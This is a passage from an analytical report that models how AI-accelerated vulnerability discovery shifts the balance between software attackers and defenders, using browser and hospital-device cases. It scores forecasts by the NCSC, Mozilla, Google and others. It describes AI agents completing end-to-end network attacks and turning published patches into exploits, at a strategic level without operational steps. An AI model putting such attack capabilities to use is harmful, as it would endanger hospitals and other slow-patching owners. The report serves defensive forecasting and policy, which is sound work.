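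| None | 24 | 535 | 927 |
| Starting stock of 500 | 14 | 295 | 464 |
| 5 new flaws a month | 22 | 509 | 927 |
| Maker fixes 40% a month | 3 | 506 | 993 |
| Attackers find 1% a month | 13 | 525 | 918 |
| Exploits take 6 days | 23 | 533 | 926 |
| Installation half-life halved | 23 | 315 | – |

For the browser, the maker's search for flaws matters most by far. Improving that search hardly helps the hospital, and it makes the device less secure, because each fix for newer versions shows attackers a flaw the device still has. The device's owner can disconnect it or put it behind a firewall. Withholding fixes would be a poor remedy, since it would leave everyone else exposed to whatever flaws attackers find.

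The hospital gains most from a smaller starting stock, and almost as much from faster installation. But the first benefit wears off. Once the stock has settled at its floor, the hospital has about 119 usable flaws whatever its starting stock, and halving the installation half-life cuts that to 61. If AI doubles the inflow of flaws, the maker's fixes and the attackers' searches all at once, the hospital's long-run total almost doubles, to 234, while the browser's stays at about 5.

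Cutting the time to exploit from 30 days to 3 has little effect on the number of usable flaws. The hospital's total rises by only 4%. The browser's usable flaws from published fixes nearly triple, but only from about 0.4 to 1.2. But the count leaves out how many machines a new exploit can reach in a day, and that reach is what makes faster exploits dangerous to owners who patch promptly.

The attackers' 2% is the least certain input. *The Day After the Zero-Days*, a post on a researcher's website, argues for assuming that attackers are as capable as defenders. It describes using weaker models, one of them open-weight, to find a flaw in an operating system kernel that Claude Mythos had also found. Australia's signals intelligence agency also warns that it is no longer safe to assume attackers are many months behind, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*.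 If attackers, like defenders, find 20% a month, the browser's total rises from 24 to 105, while the hospital's rises only from 535 to 618. The safety of the best-defended products therefore depends heavily on defenders searching more than attackers do.

### What more detailed models add

Assuming a constant half-life probably underestimates how long the slowest repairs take. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, studied more than 4,000 flaws from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. They found that repair times have a long tail, with some flaws staying open far longer than a constant rate would predict. They also showed mathematically that speeding up attackers and defenders equally can increase the rate of successful exploits.

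*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that attackers working on a flaw attract others. The growth rate of the number of attackers is the rate at which each attracts others minus the rate at which each finishes and leaves. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if this growth rate is lower than both the defenders' discovery rate and their spare patching capacity.

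Suppose each attacker attracts others at a rate of 3 a month and leaves at a rate of 2, so growth is 1, and defenders discover flaws at a rate of 1.5. If AI doubles attraction and discovery but attackers leave no faster, growth rises to 4 and discovery only to 3. The average number of attackers per flaw then becomes infinite, because the few flaws that stay open longest attract enormous numbers of them. The example shows how equal improvements can hurt defenders, although no real program has infinitely many attackers, and the average stays finite in a second version of the model, in which attackers lose interest.

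Hospitals also face attacks that spread between machines. Faghani simulated networks of 260 connected systems, including some where a few hubs had most of the connections. With discovery eight times faster than normal, doubling repair capacity in these hub networks gave a risk score of 0.66, weakening the links between systems gave 0.83, and doing both gave 0.62. The paper's abstract ranks weaker links ahead of faster repair in such networks, but faster repair has the lower risk score in its results table.

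### The forecasts that can be checked

Britain's NCSC has made the forecasts that are easiest to score, because it gives dates and uses probability terms with fixed ranges. "Almost certainly", for example, means 95% to 100%, according to an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. Shortly after that period ended, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI was contributing to faster and larger attacks but that its effect on their frequency was unknown. The predicted direction was therefore probably right, but nobody can say how much of the increase AI caused.

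The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, is more specific. It says the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. By late 2026, VulnCheck and Rapid7 had measured short or shrinking delays, and attackers had exploited at least twice as many n-days per month as in 2025. The evidence so far supports this prediction, although the NCSC didn't say which measure of delay it meant.

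The NCSC also expected a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large number that don't, because not everyone would have AI tools for defense. Health care fits this description. Paubox reports that health care organizations fixed 6% of the security risks identified in the first half of 2026, down from 23% a year earlier. The number of serious flaws they encountered rose by 60%. If all identified risks grew by the same percentage, organizations fixed fewer than 10 risks in the later period for every 23 they fixed in the earlier one, so a growing list of problems would not explain the whole drop. But some organizations patched more slowly than others long before AI, and the NCSC didn't say how large a gap would count as a divide.

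Its weakest prediction was that the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks was "unlikely to 2027" because skilled people would still be needed. In AISI's test network, GPT-6.2 Astra completed such an attack in all twelve runs, though no security team was watching. Outside the laboratory, Google found a framework that turned patches into exploits with no person involved. Cosandal and colleagues cite a report that one attacker used hundreds of AI agents against PaperCut servers. The attacker reportedly first ran code on a victim's machine in under four hours and compromised at least 440 servers in 48 countries.

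The NCSC's prediction failed if it was about what AI can do. If it was about attacks on defended organizations, whether it failed depends on what counts as "advanced" and how much of the work a person may do, neither of which the NCSC defined. By December 2025, Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (2025) described attacks carried out entirely by AI as unavoidable.

In May 2026, the NCSC warned of a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposed years of neglected flaws. Computer Weekly quotes the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse as expecting a "forced correction" across all types of software. Monthly disclosures did double between January and August. But Mozilla had already released its 271 fixes in April, so part of what the NCSC predicted was already happening.

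In a related remark in April, Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said that the time for applying critical patches was coming down from days to minutes (Sky News' *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (2026)). The remark is too vague to score because he didn't say for which systems or by when. Most hospitals could not patch nearly that fast.

### Attackers first, defenders later

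Guo and colleagues expect AI to help attackers more in the short term, partly because an attacker can retry after a failure, while a defender's false alarm can interrupt a business and a missed attack can let an intruder in. Testing and installing fixes also takes longer than exploiting a flaw. Defenders may gain the advantage later through early access to new models, automatically checked patches and software with proven security properties.

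Guo and colleagues' main forecast can't be scored, because they don't say how long the short term lasts or how to measure the benefit. Some of their reasons can be checked. Fixing flaws and installing the fixes did remain slow, and Anthropic did give defenders early access to Mythos Preview. But they also suggested that the randomness of AI searches might lead attackers and defenders to different flaws, and the large overlap between models in Galea Curmi and Wilde's test is some evidence against this.

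In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier wrote in October 2025 that AI agents threatened to give attackers a complete advantage unless new kinds of AI-assisted defense arose. They reasoned that AI makes rare expertise easy to obtain. They also sketched four stages of defense: AI helps researchers find flaws, companies make this routine, developers find and repair flaws before release, and finally customers patch other companies' software themselves.

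The first stage has clearly arrived, and Mozilla's plan to scan every change to Firefox belongs to the third. The fourth would help hospitals most, but customers who patch a product without the maker's approval may break it and be left with the liability. The warning can't be proved wrong, because any success for defenders would count as a new kind of defense. The essay includes the caveat "These are all speculations."

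The essay wrongly says that teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 54 new vulnerabilities. The organizers had planted those 54, and the teams also found 18 real ones, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. The organizers also corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63. This raises the share that the teams found to 86%, from the widely quoted 77%, and the share they patched to 68%, from 61%.

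On April 16, 2026, Google's deSouza forecast a "critical window of risk". He expected cheaper zero-days to bring mass exploitation, more ransomware and extortion, and more activity from groups that had previously used their exploits sparingly. He thought meaningful shifts were almost certain within a year, or by April 2027. Google's count of exploited flaws has since risen, which is consistent with the forecast, but two other companies' counts stayed flat. He didn't say when the window would end, and almost any change would count as a "meaningful shift".

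The same month, Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* predicted who would benefit: "The defense eventually, probably". Schneier and a co-author expected this mainly for phones, browsers and major internet services, which are easy to patch and whose flaws are easy to verify. They thought there might be "a few years of constant hacks" for cars, fridges, industrial equipment and old banking systems. These groups closely match the three cases in the model, but the article adds a fourth, large cloud systems, where AI can easily flag possible flaws but engineers struggle to confirm them. The forecast is too recent to score, and scoring it would require defining how many hacks count as "constant".

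### A decisive win, or no verdict

In April 2026, Mozilla made the bolder claim that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." It argues that makers of critical software had fought attackers to a draw by making exploits too expensive for most of them, and that AI could end the draw by making every vulnerability cheap to find.

Read literally, no outcome could prove the claim wrong, because defenders could have a chance to win and still lose. The stronger claim, that defenders can find every flaw, was still unproven in the autumn. Mozilla was then fixing about ten times as many flaws a month as in 2025, but that number doesn't show how often attackers succeed. Judging the claim fairly would take several years of data on zero-days that attackers used against Firefox. Even complete success would cover only products like the browser in the model, whose makers search hard for flaws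 and whose users update quickly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't forecast whether attackers or defenders will gain the advantage. It says the outcome depends partly on who gets access to models, how governments and companies fund research, and what standards they set for deployment. For instance, defenders in critical sectors lack a standard way to check the quality of AI tools, while attackers don't need one. One of the report's reasons for caution, that AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long attacks with many stages, was soon out of date. The report made that claim in February, and ten months later AISI published the twelve successes of GPT-6.2 Astra.

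### The fuzzing wave of the 2010s

The nearest precedent is the spread of fuzzing. In 2013 Michał Zalewski released AFL, a free fuzzer that tracked which altered inputs reached new parts of a program. Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to run fuzzers continuously on open-source projects. As with AI, both attackers and defenders could use the tools, and defenders found a backlog of old flaws.

Fuzzing left attackers and defenders in the draw that Mozilla describes. Software makers with many machines could do far more fuzzing than most attackers, but attackers could still look for bugs by reading the code that fuzzers handled badly.

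Making flaws easier to find didn't guarantee quick repair either. In the OSS-Fuzz data, some flaws took much longer to fix than most. Yun and colleagues replayed those data with a program that shifted repair effort over time, and the average number of open flaws fell by more than 90% on the same budget. A replay can't show whether volunteers could change their priorities so quickly.

If AI followed the same course as fuzzing, defenders would fix record numbers of flaws for a few years, then both sides would use it routinely and again neither would gain a lasting advantage. But a fuzzer only produces inputs that make a program fail. A person still has to understand the failure, write the exploit and break into a network, while an AI agent can do all of this. An agent can also study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, which makes slow installation more dangerous than it was in the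 2010s. Defenders also get more from AI than from fuzzers, because it can write patches, rewrite old code and watch for intruders.

The number of attackers may also grow more. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that ready-made hacking tools had already let people attack without much skill, and that most current AI systems, not just the best, can carry out attacks automatically. Finally, a fuzzer finds fewer new bugs the longer it runs on the same code, but a stronger model can find a new wave of them. The draw between attackers and defenders could therefore take longer to return, and might last only until the next model arrives.

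### Questions that would separate the forecasts

To score future forecasts fairly, researchers should fix the measure, the threshold and the date in advance. For example, Mozilla's claim would pass a demanding test if attackers used fewer than half as many zero-days against browsers in 2028 as in 2026, and investigators looked equally hard for them in both years. The table lists other measurements on which the forecasts differ.

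| Question | Result that would favor the defenders' case | Result that would favor the attackers' case | Forecast it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many severe flaws does a new model find in an old Firefox release after developers have fixed everything earlier models found? | Almost none, for several new models in a row | Hundreds each time | Mozilla |
| How long after a fix does the first exploit appear, leaving out zero-days? | The median stops falling | It drops to hours for most serious flaws | NCSC |
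| What share of hospital machines lack the patch on that day? | It falls each year | It stays near 100% | NCSC's digital divide |
| Can AI complete an attack on a company with an alert security team, with no human help after someone picks the target? | Defenders stop nearly all attempts | Attempts regularly succeed | NCSC's "unlikely" |
| How soon does an open-weight model match the best restricted model on the same unpatched code? | After defenders have installed most fixes | Before then | Guo and colleagues on early access |
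| How do small companies' losses change compared with large ones'? | Both fall | Small companies' losses rise sharply | Murphy and Stone |

Some of these results could favor different sides at once. If new models find almost nothing in Firefox while hospitals fall further behind, Mozilla would be right about browsers and the NCSC about the divide. Researchers would also need to count hospital scanners separately, because a hospital that patches its office computers in a day and its scanners in two years would look respectable on average.
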